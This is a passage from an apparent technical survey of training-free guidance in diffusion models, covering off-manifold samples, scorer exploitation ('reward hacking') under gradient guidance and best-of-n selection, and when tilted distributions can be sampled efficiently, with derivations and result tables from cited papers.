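Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) analysed how samples can fail to return to the data in *What does guidance do?*. In their example, two classes occupy separate intervals on a line. With exact scores, strong guidance carries a partly denoised sample past the outer edge of its class, and later denoising brings it back. But training samples almost never reach the region beyond that edge, so the network can be wrong there and still have a tiny average error. However small that average error is, they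 construct a case in which strong enough guidance leaves nearly every sample permanently outside the data. They suggest using the largest guidance strength at which samples don't move outward and then back.

### Leaving a circle

Suppose the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. The average of two opposite points, such as $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, is the centre, where there are no data.

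At $(1,0)$, a reward that increases with both coordinates has the gradient $(1,1)$. The first component points outward, perpendicular to the circle, and the second points along it. Backpropagation through the prior filters out some of the perpendicular component. For a typical partial sample at $\alpha_t = 0.99$, multiplying by $J_t$ keeps 99% of the component along the circle and only 1% of the perpendicular one. At $\alpha_t = 0.6$ it keeps 40% and 29%, so early in sampling it shrinks both components by similar amounts. Methods that skip this backward pass keep both components in full.

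A push along the circle can also move a sample off it, because the push is straight and the circle curves. A step of 0.1 from $(1,0)$ ends at a distance of 1.005 from the centre, and a step of 1 ends at 1.41. Whether such an error matters depends on the noise level. An error of 0.05 is half a standard deviation when $\sigma_t = 0.1$, and five standard deviations when $\sigma_t = 0.01$.

Blurred clean estimates misdirect guidance even when every step is tiny. The clean estimate averages over part of the unit circle, so it lies inside the circle. Its typical distance from the centre is 0.07 at $\alpha_t = 0.1$, 0.51 at $\alpha_t = 0.6$ and 0.99 at $\alpha_t = 0.99$. Suppose the reward is $r(x) = -\|x\|^2$. Every point on the circle has reward −1, so the tilted distribution equals the prior and exact guidance has no effect. But the reward rises to 0 at the centre, where there is no data, so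 plug-in guidance pushes the sample inward.

With a perfect prior and a deterministic sampler, let $w = \|x_t\|/\sigma_t$ and $\tau = \alpha_t/\sigma_t$, which grows as the noise falls. The guided sample then follows

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} = A(\tau w)\,\big(1 - 2\lambda A'(\tau w)\big),$$

where $A$ is the distance of the clean estimate from the centre (a ratio of Bessel functions, $I_1/I_0$). Near the centre $A'$ is about 1/2, so when $\lambda > 1$ the right-hand side is negative there and nearby samples can't escape. Up to $\lambda = 1$, every sample still reaches the circle. At $\lambda = 2$, about 30% end at the centre, and at $\lambda = 10$ practically all of them do.

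*On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* (Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy, 2026) attributes implausible samples to errors in the score or to steps that are too coarse. It proves that with exact scores, guided samples converge to the region occupied by the target class, for any guidance strength of at least 1. The theorem assumes that each class fills a convex region, though Cao et al. expect it to hold more widely. This explanation doesn't fully account for failures in zero-shot guidance, because the theorem's guidance term is the exact gradient of the class probability of a *noisy* sample, which zero-shot methods don't have. On the circle, the plug-in estimate is enough to cause the failure.

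Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion*, attribute the problem to the plug-in estimate. They prove that the gap between the average loss of the possible endings and the loss of their average can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. However, even a large gap pushes samples only if it varies with $x_t$, because a constant gap has no gradient. On the circle, the gap shrinks toward the edge, and this variation produces the inward push.

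### Projection through an autoencoder

An autoencoder compresses a sample into a short code and reconstructs the sample from it. A good autoencoder for the circle would store only an angle. The full version of MPGD uses an autoencoder in one of two ways. MPGD-AE reconstructs the clean estimate before scoring it, so the gradient passes through the autoencoder and loses its perpendicular part. MPGD-Z changes the code and then decodes it, so in the circle example the new estimate always has radius 1.

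The guarantee assumes a perfect autoencoder and a flat manifold, so it doesn't cover a circle. The autoencoder also helps least early in sampling, when the blurred estimates lie near the circle's centre, where the angle is undefined.

He et al. tested both versions by guiding a face model toward the identity in a reference photograph. In the table, lower is better in every column. KID, like FID, measures how far the generated faces are from real ones.

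| Method | KID | Identity mismatch | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.0442 | 1.39 | 3.4 s |
| FreeDoM | 0.0452 | 0.57 | 10.7 s |
| LGD | 0.0448 | 0.68 | 14.6 s |
| MPGD, no projection | 0.0473 | 0.52 | 5.8 s |
| MPGD-AE | 0.0467 | 0.53 | 7.8 s |
| MPGD-Z | 0.0445 | 0.58 | 6.9 s |

Projection brought the faces closer to real ones but weakened the match to the reference. MPGD-Z and FreeDoM struck almost the same balance between the two, so MPGD-Z's clearest advantage here is speed. Projection improved image quality much more when the task was to sharpen low-resolution faces. The 2024 benchmark tested MPGD only without projection, so its poor FID on ImageNet in that benchmark isn't evidence against projection.

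He et al. argue that latent diffusion models need no separate projection, because their decoder already turns every code into an image. Lee and Lee's results suggest that the decoder is not enough. They used DPS to guide DiT, a latent diffusion model, toward the style of a painting. As guidance grew stronger, the share of images that a classifier still assigned to their original class fell from 89% to 1.5%.

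*ManifoldGD* (2026), a method for building small training sets from large ones, estimates the manifold of noisy samples at each step and removes the part of the guidance perpendicular to it. It does this without projecting through an autoencoder.

### The spherical constraint

Yang and colleagues control the length of the step instead of its direction. An ordinary random sampling step adds Gaussian noise to the mean $\mu_\theta$, and in $d$ dimensions that noise almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{d}\,s_t$. Their method, DSG, replaces the noise with a push of exactly this length along the reward's gradient:

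$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, t) + \sqrt{d}\, s_t\, \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}.$$

Since this removes the randomness, they usually mix the push with ordinary noise and rescale the result to the same length. Ding and colleagues' robot method also uses this rule.

DSG improved on DPS in three restoration tasks with photographs of faces. FID fell from 21.2 to 15.8 for filling in missing pixels, from 39.4 to 30.3 for increasing resolution and from 44.1 to 28.2 for deblurring. The advantage was much greater with few sampling steps, because DSG tolerates large guidance updates while DPS needs many small ones to reach the target. With 100 steps, accuracy on missing pixels, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, was 27.7 decibels for DPS and 31.0 for DSG. With 20 steps, it was 12.1 for DPS and 27.5 for DSG.

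As with optimised noise, a push can have the same length as typical random noise and still be atypical. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, that length, $\sqrt{d}$, is about 443. Random noise of this length usually moves the sample about one standard deviation in any given direction, but a pure DSG push moves it 443 standard deviations in the direction of the gradient. Even a mixture with 10% guidance moves it about 49. The constraint keeps the amount of noise right, but the scorer determines the direction. In restoration, the measurements make that direction fairly trustworthy, so these results may not carry over to a learned classifier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DSG reduces variety and that mixing in noise only partly restores it.

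MPGD uses a simpler way to keep the amount of noise roughly right, changing the clean estimate and leaving the predicted noise alone. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) describes a similar method in CFG++, which corrects classifier-free guidance.

### Giving the prior time to repair

Re-noising makes small errors smaller relative to the noise level. A sample that is 0.1 off the circle is two standard deviations away when $\sigma_t = 0.05$, but only half a standard deviation away once added noise raises $\sigma_t$ to 0.2, so the denoiser can treat it as an ordinary input. Re-noising improved both FID and accuracy in the 2024 benchmark, but each round also applies guidance again, so error correction may not account for all of the gain.

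Another option is to stop guidance before sampling ends. In the circle example with $\lambda = 10$, if guidance stops at $\alpha_t = 0.6$, a perfect prior returns every sample to the circle. In practice, stopping early usually weakens the objective's effect, and a real prior may not return a bad intermediate sample to the data distribution.

There is little evidence for limiting guidance to part of the sampling run. *Saddle-Free Guidance* (2025) includes classifier-free guidance limited in this way in a comparison on fractal-shaped data, but classifier-free guidance differs from zero-shot guidance. Takakura and colleagues tested zero-shot methods, but their experiments measured reward, and the best interval varied with the objective.

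One can also choose a prior whose samples are harder to push off the data manifold. In 2026, Lee and Lee trained identical small networks on points near two crossing lines, placed in a space of up to 512 dimensions, and guided them with DPS. In 512 dimensions, 93.3% of samples stayed on the manifold when the network predicted the clean sample, 21.5% when it predicted velocity and 0.5% when it predicted noise. This is consistent with the fact that computing the clean sample from predicted noise requires dividing by $\alpha_t$, which magnifies errors in the prediction.

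FK steering selects among particles that move only by the prior's own steps, so it avoids pushing them. When Shekhar and colleagues generated handwritten digits, the average FID was 0.037 for FK steering and 1.008 for DPS. The standard deviation for DPS was four times its mean, so a few very bad runs account for much of the difference.

### Measuring departure

Most papers on training-free guidance check whether a classifier recognises the target. This check can't show whether a sample has left the data manifold, because a classifier may label an off-manifold image with confidence. Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers that introduced methods and found that only two used a measure that takes the manifold into account.

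FID compares the mean and covariance of image features in two collections, so its meaning depends on the reference collection. If an ImageNet model produces only one species of bird, its distance from ImageNet as a whole rises, even if every picture is perfect. Lee and Lee therefore also compare the guided images with photographs of the target species. At an accuracy of about 26.6%, a model that predicts noise (DiT) and one that predicts clean images (JiT-H) were about equally far from ImageNet, with FIDs of 6.7 and 6.9, but JiT-H was closer to the target species (32.9 versus 38.1). For PixelFlow, which predicts velocity, the distance from the target species fell from 44.1 to 36.2 as guidance increased, then rose to 47.7 as stronger guidance began to do harm.

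Distorted images and a lack of variety both raise FID, but nearest-neighbour measures can tell them apart. *Precision* is the share of generated images whose features lie close to those of real ones, and *recall* is the share of real images that have generated ones close by. DiT had the highest precision, at up to 0.24, but its recall stayed around 0.49, while JiT-H's recall reached 0.59. This weakens Lee and Lee's claim that predicting clean images keeps samples on the manifold most reliably. DiT's worse FID on ImageNet may come largely from repetition. The models also differ in architecture, so the crossed-lines test is better evidence for the claim.

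Judging samples by their nearest neighbours can also mislead, because a valid image with no close match in the reference set counts as a failure, and a near-copy of a training image counts as a success.

Likelihood under the prior is an imperfect measure because the most probable input can be highly atypical, as the all-zero noise vector is. It also takes a lot of computation. In their planning method, Lee and colleagues instead use the reconstruction error, the distance a sample moves when it is noised and denoised again, which takes less computation. They prove that a weighted sum of these errors over all noise levels is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, but in practice they use one noise level, which doesn't guarantee such a bound.

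People can notice distortions that image features miss, but someone who rates one picture at a time won't notice that a model keeps producing similar images. The similar poses and dark backgrounds in DiT's images became obvious only when Lee and Lee put 15 random images of each species side by side.

In some fields, researchers can check samples directly. In the largest maze for the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues counted the plans that didn't pass through walls. Only 15% to 60% of the plans from CompDiffuser, which joins segments by averaging, met this test, depending on the task. A plan that avoids every wall can still be impossible for the robot to follow.

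### Unusual samples that are not faulty

All of these measures penalize distance from known data, but a designer may want a protein or a picture unlike any in the training set. Tilting the distribution can also make rare samples common. Blond men made up about 1% of one face dataset, but their rarity does not make a guided picture of one less realistic.

The prior's density can separate rare samples from faulty ones if the training data include a few of the rare ones. Suppose one stretch of the circle holds a thousandth of the usual density of points, and every point has a scatter of 0.05. The natural log of the density is then about 7 below normal on that stretch and about 196 below normal at the centre. A moderate reward can therefore make the rare stretch common without making the centre likely.

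The prior's density can't separate valid new samples from invalid ones when the training data miss a whole region. Suppose every point on the unit circle is valid, but the training data cover only the upper half. The valid point $(0,-1)$ is $\sqrt{2}$ from the nearest training point, while the invalid centre is only 1 away. An exact model of the training data would therefore rank the centre above the valid point. If both have the same reward, no guidance strength can reverse that order. A trained network may happen to fill in the lower half correctly, but we can't confirm this from its density. Someone has to check the sample against something other than the prior, such as a physical simulation or a laboratory measurement.

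Guidance can also produce unusual samples that satisfy the objective no better than typical ones. In Chidambaram and colleagues' example of two separate classes, every point in the target class fits the label equally well, so raising the guidance strength shouldn't change the target distribution. Yet even with exact scores, the guided samples crowded toward the edge of the target class farthest from the other class. A test for off-manifold samples would not flag them, because they remained within the region covered by the data.

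## Exploiting the scorer instead of meeting the objective

A sample can stay within the data distribution and still miss the objective. Guidance can keep raising the score while the quality it should measure stagnates or falls, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

Some scorers react to patterns that people can't see. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) describes how imperceptible, meaningless edits to a photograph can raise an ordinary classifier's confidence in a different class. A gradient that produces such edits is called an *adversarial gradient*.

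A scorer can also be accurate but measure too little. GenEval, for example, checks only the requested objects. According to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), models fine-tuned on checkable rewards tend to leave out or simplify backgrounds. The requested objects are present, so a more accurate checker would give the same score. The brightness reward that turned a black duck white also measured too little.

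In other cases the picture looks normal and the scorer ranks it too high. *Flash-BoN* (2026) gives an example in which ImageReward chose among several candidate images and gave its highest score to one containing a banana that violated the prompt. Selecting an image doesn't change its pixels, so nothing had pushed this one away from the data.

The banana image exploited its scorer while staying within the data distribution, but samples can also leave the distribution without exploiting the scorer. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, nothing was wrong with the classifier, but strong guidance could strand samples outside the data because the prior's network made errors there. A realism check therefore won't catch the banana image, and a better scorer won't fix a bad sampler. For instance, one-point guidance overshoots even with a perfect reward.

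### Why ready-made classifiers give misleading gradients

Shen and colleagues trace adversarial gradients to a lack of smoothness. They assume that an off-the-shelf classifier's output can change sharply when its input barely changes. The usual measure of smoothness is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. A small constant limits how much a faint pattern can raise the classifier's score.

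A classifier can be accurate and still have a very large constant. Suppose the ideal loss has a slope of −1 along some direction, and the classifier's loss adds a ripple, $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$. The ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001, which hardly affects any prediction. But it changes the slope by up to 10, so the gradient points the wrong way almost half the time.

Averaging over noise removes such ripples. Define the smoothed loss

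$$\hat\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[\ell(x + \sigma\varepsilon)\big].$$

If the size of $\ell$ never exceeds $C$, Shen and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of $\hat\ell$ is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}},$$

even if $\ell$ itself has jumps. The proof moves the derivative from the loss, which may not have one, to the Gaussian density, which always does:

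$$\nabla\hat\ell(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big].$$

The bound follows because, in any one direction, the loss contributes at most $C$ and the average size of $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. A similar calculation shows that the gradient can change at a rate of at most $2C/\sigma^2$. The paper prints $2C/\sigma$, but the integral in its proof gives $2C/\sigma^2$. In the ripple example, noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ shrinks the ripple by a factor of $e^{50}$ and leaves the slope of −1 unchanged.

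Shen and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained on noisy images give more meaningful gradients, because the noise in their training has a similar smoothing effect. They argue for this last step but don't prove it. The theorem averages one fixed loss over noise added to one image, whereas a noise-trained classifier learns to predict labels from images that are already noisy. Ordinary training doesn't directly control the classifier's gradients. Kawar and colleagues cite a proof that one can change a classifier's gradients at will without affecting its loss or accuracy, and they extend it to noise-trained classifiers.

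The theorem also offers less protection as sampling goes on. With $C = 1$, the bound rises from 0.8 at $\sigma = 1$ to 80 at $\sigma = 0.01$. The theorem applies only to bounded losses, and the usual negative log-probability is unbounded unless capped.

The experiments support the conclusion more directly. Shen and colleagues began with an image of random background and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, without a diffusion model. The classifier trained on noisy images produced something that looked like the target, a cock or a goldfinch, while ResNet-50, trained on clean images, produced nothing recognisable.

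They then examined how this affects guidance in the indigo-bird runs. As a reference, they measured the classifier's loss on 100 real photographs of the species. In two selected runs, the loss fell to the level of the real photographs, but guidance succeeded in only one, and the other produced the wrong image. Two selected runs can't show how often guidance fails this way, but they do show that a user can't recognise the failure from the loss.

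Sharp gradients also call for more sampling steps. Shen and colleagues bound the error of the DDIM sampler by a quantity that grows with the Lipschitz constant of the guided noise prediction. To speed up convergence, they adapt the step size to the gradient $g_t$, using a rule named after Polyak:

$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow x_{t-1} + \eta\,\frac{\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|}{\|g_t\|^2}\,g_t.$$

With 50 steps, FreeDoM failed to make faces look left when most unguided faces looked right. The adaptive step size fixed this.

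Some evidence favours ready-made classifiers over noise-trained ones. In *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) guided the same ImageNet model with both kinds and generated 10,000 images with each. The ready-made ResNet gave an FID of 7.17, and the noise-trained classifier gave 8.27. The best result, 6.94, came from using ResNet for the first 200 of 250 steps and the noise-trained classifier for the rest. The smoothness theorem would suggest the opposite order, since the protection it describes is strongest in the early steps, when the noise is heavy.

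Ma, Wang and colleagues explain the result by *calibration*, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. ResNet was the better calibrated of the two at high noise. But FID doesn't measure whether each image shows the requested class, and the noise-trained classifier did far better on class accuracy in the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

Poor calibration can also make guidance stop too soon. With two classes, the gradient of a classifier's log-probability $\log p$ is proportional to $1 - p$, and at 99.9% confidence that factor is only 0.001. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) found in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* that the most confident quarter of samples stayed near full confidence for most of the sampling run, so guidance had almost vanished while the images still lacked detail. They add a term that keeps guiding samples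 toward the target class after the classifier becomes confident.

### Making the scorer harder to exploit

Gaussian smoothing would need too many noisy copies of an image, so Shen and colleagues average over ordinary image edits. They shift, resize, recolour or partly cover the clean estimate in ten random ways, score every version and average the gradients. These edits weaken patterns that depend on the exact position of each pixel, but a bird remains recognisable after a small shift. With this *random augmentation*, the target's colour and shape began to appear in ResNet-50's accumulated gradients. Using ten versions added only about 6% to the time per step, because the scorer is much smaller than the prior.

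Adding both random augmentation and the Polyak step size to FreeDoM improved its results in guidance tests. For faces that had to match a sketch, FID fell from 52.2 to 41.3, and the mismatch with the sketch fell from 34.2 to 30.4. For ImageNet pictures guided by a text prompt, the prompt-matching score rose from 25.9 to 27.7.

These results don't separate the two changes, and the step size may account for much of the gain. Shen and colleagues left augmentation out of a test on human motion because the objectives were simple formulas with no neural network to exploit. The adaptive step size alone cut the penalty for hitting obstacles while walking from 7.55 to 0.31. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can fully remove adversarial gradients without training.

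One can smooth the network itself without retraining it. A standard ResNet applies the function $\max(0, x)$ between its layers, which has a sharp corner at zero. Ma, Wang and colleagues replaced it with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big),$$

which rounds the corner off, and kept the weights as they were. At $\beta = 3$, this lowered FID from 7.17 to 6.61.

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights. Kawar and colleagues took noisy training images, perturbed each one until their classifier got it wrong or they had made seven attempts, and trained the classifier to give the right label anyway. They then used this robust classifier to guide an ImageNet model that already accepted class labels. Compared with an ordinary noise-trained classifier, it improved FID from 2.97 to 2.85 and precision from 0.78 to 0.82, but recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56. In a survey of 200 image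 pairs, 40.4% of the 5,018 answers favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one. The improvement seems real but modest, and the images became somewhat less varied.

Guidance with this classifier isn't zero-shot, because the classifier had to be trained on noisy images. A ready-made robust classifier for clean images could score the clean estimate instead. Shen and colleagues included one in their comparison of accumulated gradients, where it produced the most vivid images, but they didn't use it for guidance.

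For learned models of human taste, adversarial training is less practical, since it needs a larger model and more human labels. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, flatten the reward instead. They replace the reward of an image with the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood around it, which one gradient step approximates:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x + \delta) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right).$$

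This rule flattens narrow peaks in the reward but leaves broad ones mostly intact. The difference between the original and flattened rewards measures *sharpness*. During one fine-tuning run with HPS as the reward, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, two preference models not used in training. These correlations alone don't show that sharp rewards cause hacking, because sharpness and quality may both have drifted for other reasons during the run.

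Comparing runs with and without flattening is a better test. The table gives results for AlignProp, which fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the reward's gradient.

| Model | HPS (used in training) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised HPS but lowered PickScore, a mild case of reward hacking. Flattening raised all three scores. It raised HPS the most, so it also seems to have made the training more effective, which may explain some of the gain in the other two scores.

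Kim and Sim's full method perturbs the prior's weights as well as its images. Only the image perturbation has an obvious counterpart in zero-shot guidance, which could take the scorer's gradient at a slightly shifted clean estimate. This would require one extra pass through the scorer and none through the prior. It is an open question whether this would help zero-shot guidance, since all their experiments involve fine-tuning.

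### Selection without gradients

Best-of-$n$ and particle methods such as FK steering never use the scorer's gradient, so they are very unlikely to find an imperceptible pattern that raises the score. If a scorer is roughly linear for small changes to a 256-by-256 colour image, a change along the gradient moves the score 443 times as much as random noise of the same size typically does. The best of a million random draws moves it only about 5 times as much as a typical draw.

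Best-of-$n$ also can't make any kind of sample more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the prior. If the prior produces a fooling pattern with probability $10^{-30}$, a thousand draws raise that to at most $10^{-27}$.

The prior still regularly produces realistic images with undeservedly high scores, and selection picks them out. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

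A small error at the top of the scale is enough. Let $u$ be a sample's rank according to the scorer, from 0 to 1. Suppose its true quality equals $u$ as long as $u$ is below 0.95, but everything in the scorer's top 5% is worthless. The rank of the best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, so its average true quality is

$$\int_0^{0.95} u \cdot n u^{n-1}\, du = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}.$$

| $n$ | Average rank according to the scorer | Average true quality |
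|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

The scorer is right about 95% of samples but wrong about the 5% it scores highest. A batch of $n = 64$ almost always includes one of those, so the scorer's choices are nearly useless at that size.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, average true quality rises steadily, falls steadily, or changes direction exactly once as $n$ grows. Which happens depends on the scorer. They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows steady improvement.

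To measure the curves, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true scores. They then selected among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true score rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the small model's score kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes such declines to atypical responses that appear only in large batches and that the reward model's training data covered poorly.

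*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) generated images with FLUX.1 for 200 varied prompts and selected among them with different scorers, including an ensemble that picks the image with the best average rank across three scorers. Each search used enough computation to generate 96 images per prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal model that took no part in the selection, graded the results from 0 to 100.

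| Selected by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting for beauty slightly weakened the match with the prompt (CLIPScore), and selecting for the match slightly reduced beauty. Gemini's grade rose in every case, so the scorers' biases did limited harm. With the ensemble, the grade kept rising with more search, from 84.3 without search to 85.2 after 4 rounds, 86.4 after 16 and 88.1 after 64. Most of that gain came from originality and accuracy to the prompt, while the grade for visual quality hardly changed.

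The decline that Khalaf and colleagues observed in text doesn't appear here, though it might with a larger search or a weaker scorer. Ma, Tong and colleagues suggest that the images didn't get worse because selection doesn't change the prior, so each image is still one that the model would normally produce.

On ImageNet, selecting images by a classifier's confidence first improved FID and then worsened it as the search grew. Precision kept rising while recall fell, so the individual images were good but increasingly alike. The classifier scores each image separately, so its scores don't account for repetition across images.

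*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some researchers suspect, based on fine-tuning experiments, that methods with direct access to a reward's gradient are more prone to hacking. The evidence on selection fits that view, at least for imperceptible patterns. But particle methods select repeatedly within one run, so a few particles can exploit a scorer more than best-of-$n$ with the same number of samples. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that people could use images found by search as adversarial examples, either to attack the scorer or to train a more robust one.

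### Ensembles and early stopping

An ensemble of scorers helps if its members make different mistakes. In the FLUX.1 test, the ensemble got the highest grade from Gemini even though it didn't have the top score on any of its three members. But adding a poor scorer can make the ensemble worse. On a second set of prompts, which test whether objects have the right colours, shapes and textures, selecting by aesthetic score alone lowered the texture result from 0.63 to 0.58. The ensemble, which includes the aesthetic scorer, did worse than ImageReward alone in all six categories.

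The choice of scorer also affects how long the search takes. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) found the least hacking on such prompts with ImageReward and LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model. LLaVA-OneVision took almost as long to score an image as the generator took to make it, about 0.8 seconds, while ImageReward was about 20 times faster.

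Another defence is to stop before the true quality falls. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, looks for the $n$ at which the average true quality $r_t$ stops improving:

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

In the example with the worthless top 5%, the solution is 3.9, so a user should draw four samples. HedgeTune can also tune $\lambda$ for importance sampling. In a synthetic test where the scorer was wrong about its top 5% of responses, importance sampling with the tuned $\lambda$ gave a true score about 10% higher than plain best-of-$n$ once $n$ reached about 50.

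However, HedgeTune requires true scores for a calibration set. These could come from people or from a better scorer that is too slow to use for every sample. Without these scores, a user can't tell where the true score peaks, because the score used for selection keeps rising past that point.

### Detecting exploitation

The basic check is to score the results with a model that was not used for guidance, as Singhal and colleagues did in the toxicity test of FK steering. Recording both the guiding score and the held-out score at several guidance strengths or batch sizes is more informative, because exploitation begins to outweigh real improvement where the two scores diverge.

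A held-out scorer is less useful if it shares the original's faults. When Shen and colleagues guided ImageNet pictures with one CLIP model, they evaluated the results with a larger CLIP model to reduce the influence of adversarial images. That is better than using the same model twice, but two CLIP models may share biases.

Even FID isn't fully independent, because it relies on the features of an image classifier called Inception. Kawar and colleagues cite the concern that guidance with another classifier may act as an indirect attack on Inception, which could improve FID without visibly improving the images. A held-out scorer is also no longer independent once someone uses it to choose the settings.

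Human ratings can catch flaws that the models share. They are especially useful against imperceptible patterns, because a score that jumps while people see no difference is a clear warning that the scorer is being exploited. But small studies can miss modest effects. In Kawar and colleagues' survey, about 55.5% of the answers that expressed a preference favoured the robust classifier. It would take roughly 330 independent votes for a preference of that size to be two standard errors from an even split. Kim and Sim had 17 raters and describe their study as supporting evidence only.

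It also helps to record how far guidance has moved the samples from the prior. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence from the prior is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or about 3.6 for 96 samples. For a sampler that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s_t$ at each step, one can add up

$$\sum_t \frac{\|\delta_t\|^2}{2 s_t^2},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the shift that guidance makes at step $t$. The average of this sum over many runs is an upper limit on the divergence of the finished samples, and it takes almost no extra computation. In a 256-by-256 colour image, a shift only a tenth as long as the random noise adds 983 to the sum in a single step. Later denoising may undo much of that, so the limit can be very loose, but it shows how much more room gradients have than selection does.

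Zhai and colleagues, who proposed the MIRA penalty for noise optimisation, link this kind of drift to images that no longer follow their prompts. A large distance is a reason to inspect the samples, but it doesn't prove exploitation, because meeting a valid but rare request also requires a large distance. Exploitation can also occur at a small distance, since selecting from a modest batch is enough to find an image like the one with the banana.

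## Which objectives can be sampled efficiently, and which cannot

A perfect scorer and a flawless prior would remove many of the failures described so far, but some tilted distributions may still be impossible to sample quickly. Suppose a sampler can look up the exact score of any noisy sample at any noise level. Without a reward, it can sample any prior whose samples have bounded size in *polynomial time*, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of dimensions. The question is whether any algorithm can do the same for the tilted distribution when the reward is a short formula.

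A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think no fast algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem, even in *randomised polynomial time*, where the algorithm can make random choices and only has to be right with high probability.

### Linear rewards

The easiest case is a linear reward, $r(x) = v \cdot x$, such as the average brightness of an image in a model that works on pixels. Fast exact sampling is possible for every such reward, as Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi showed in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026). The score of the noisy tilted distribution is

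$$\nabla \log p^*_t(x_t) = \frac{\lambda v}{\alpha_t} + \nabla \log p_t\!\left(x_t + \frac{\lambda \sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t}\, v\right),$$

which is the prior's own score at a shifted point, plus a constant vector. To prove it, write the noisy tilted density as an integral over $x_0$ of

$$p(x_0)\,\exp\!\left(\lambda\, v\cdot x_0 - \frac{\|x_t - \alpha_t x_0\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

Completing the square absorbs the linear term into the Gaussian, which moves the Gaussian's centre to the shifted point and leaves a factor $e^{\lambda v \cdot x_t/\alpha_t}$ outside the integral. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the formula.

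A Gaussian prior confirms it. With prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, reward $r(x) = x$ and $\alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$, the prior's score is $-x_t$ at every noise level, so the formula gives

$$\frac{\lambda}{\alpha_t} - x_t - \frac{\lambda\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t} = \lambda\alpha_t - x_t.$$

The tilted distribution is $\mathcal{N}(\lambda, 1)$. Its noisy version is $\mathcal{N}(\lambda\alpha_t, 1)$, which has exactly this score.

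By Tweedie's formula, the tilted clean estimate is the prior's clean estimate at the shifted point. This also gives the modes the correct weights. For a prior that produces only $-1$ and $+1$, the clean estimate changes from $\tanh(\alpha_t x_t/\sigma_t^2)$ to $\tanh(\alpha_t x_t/\sigma_t^2 + \lambda)$. At pure noise this equals $\tanh\lambda$, the mean of the tilted distribution.

For a linear reward, the DPS gradient $\lambda J_t^\top v$ is a first-order approximation of the exact guidance term, obtained by expanding the shifted score. The exact term needs only an evaluation of the prior at a different point, with no backward pass. Moitra and colleagues later noted that the work on GLASS Flows already contained the result implicitly.

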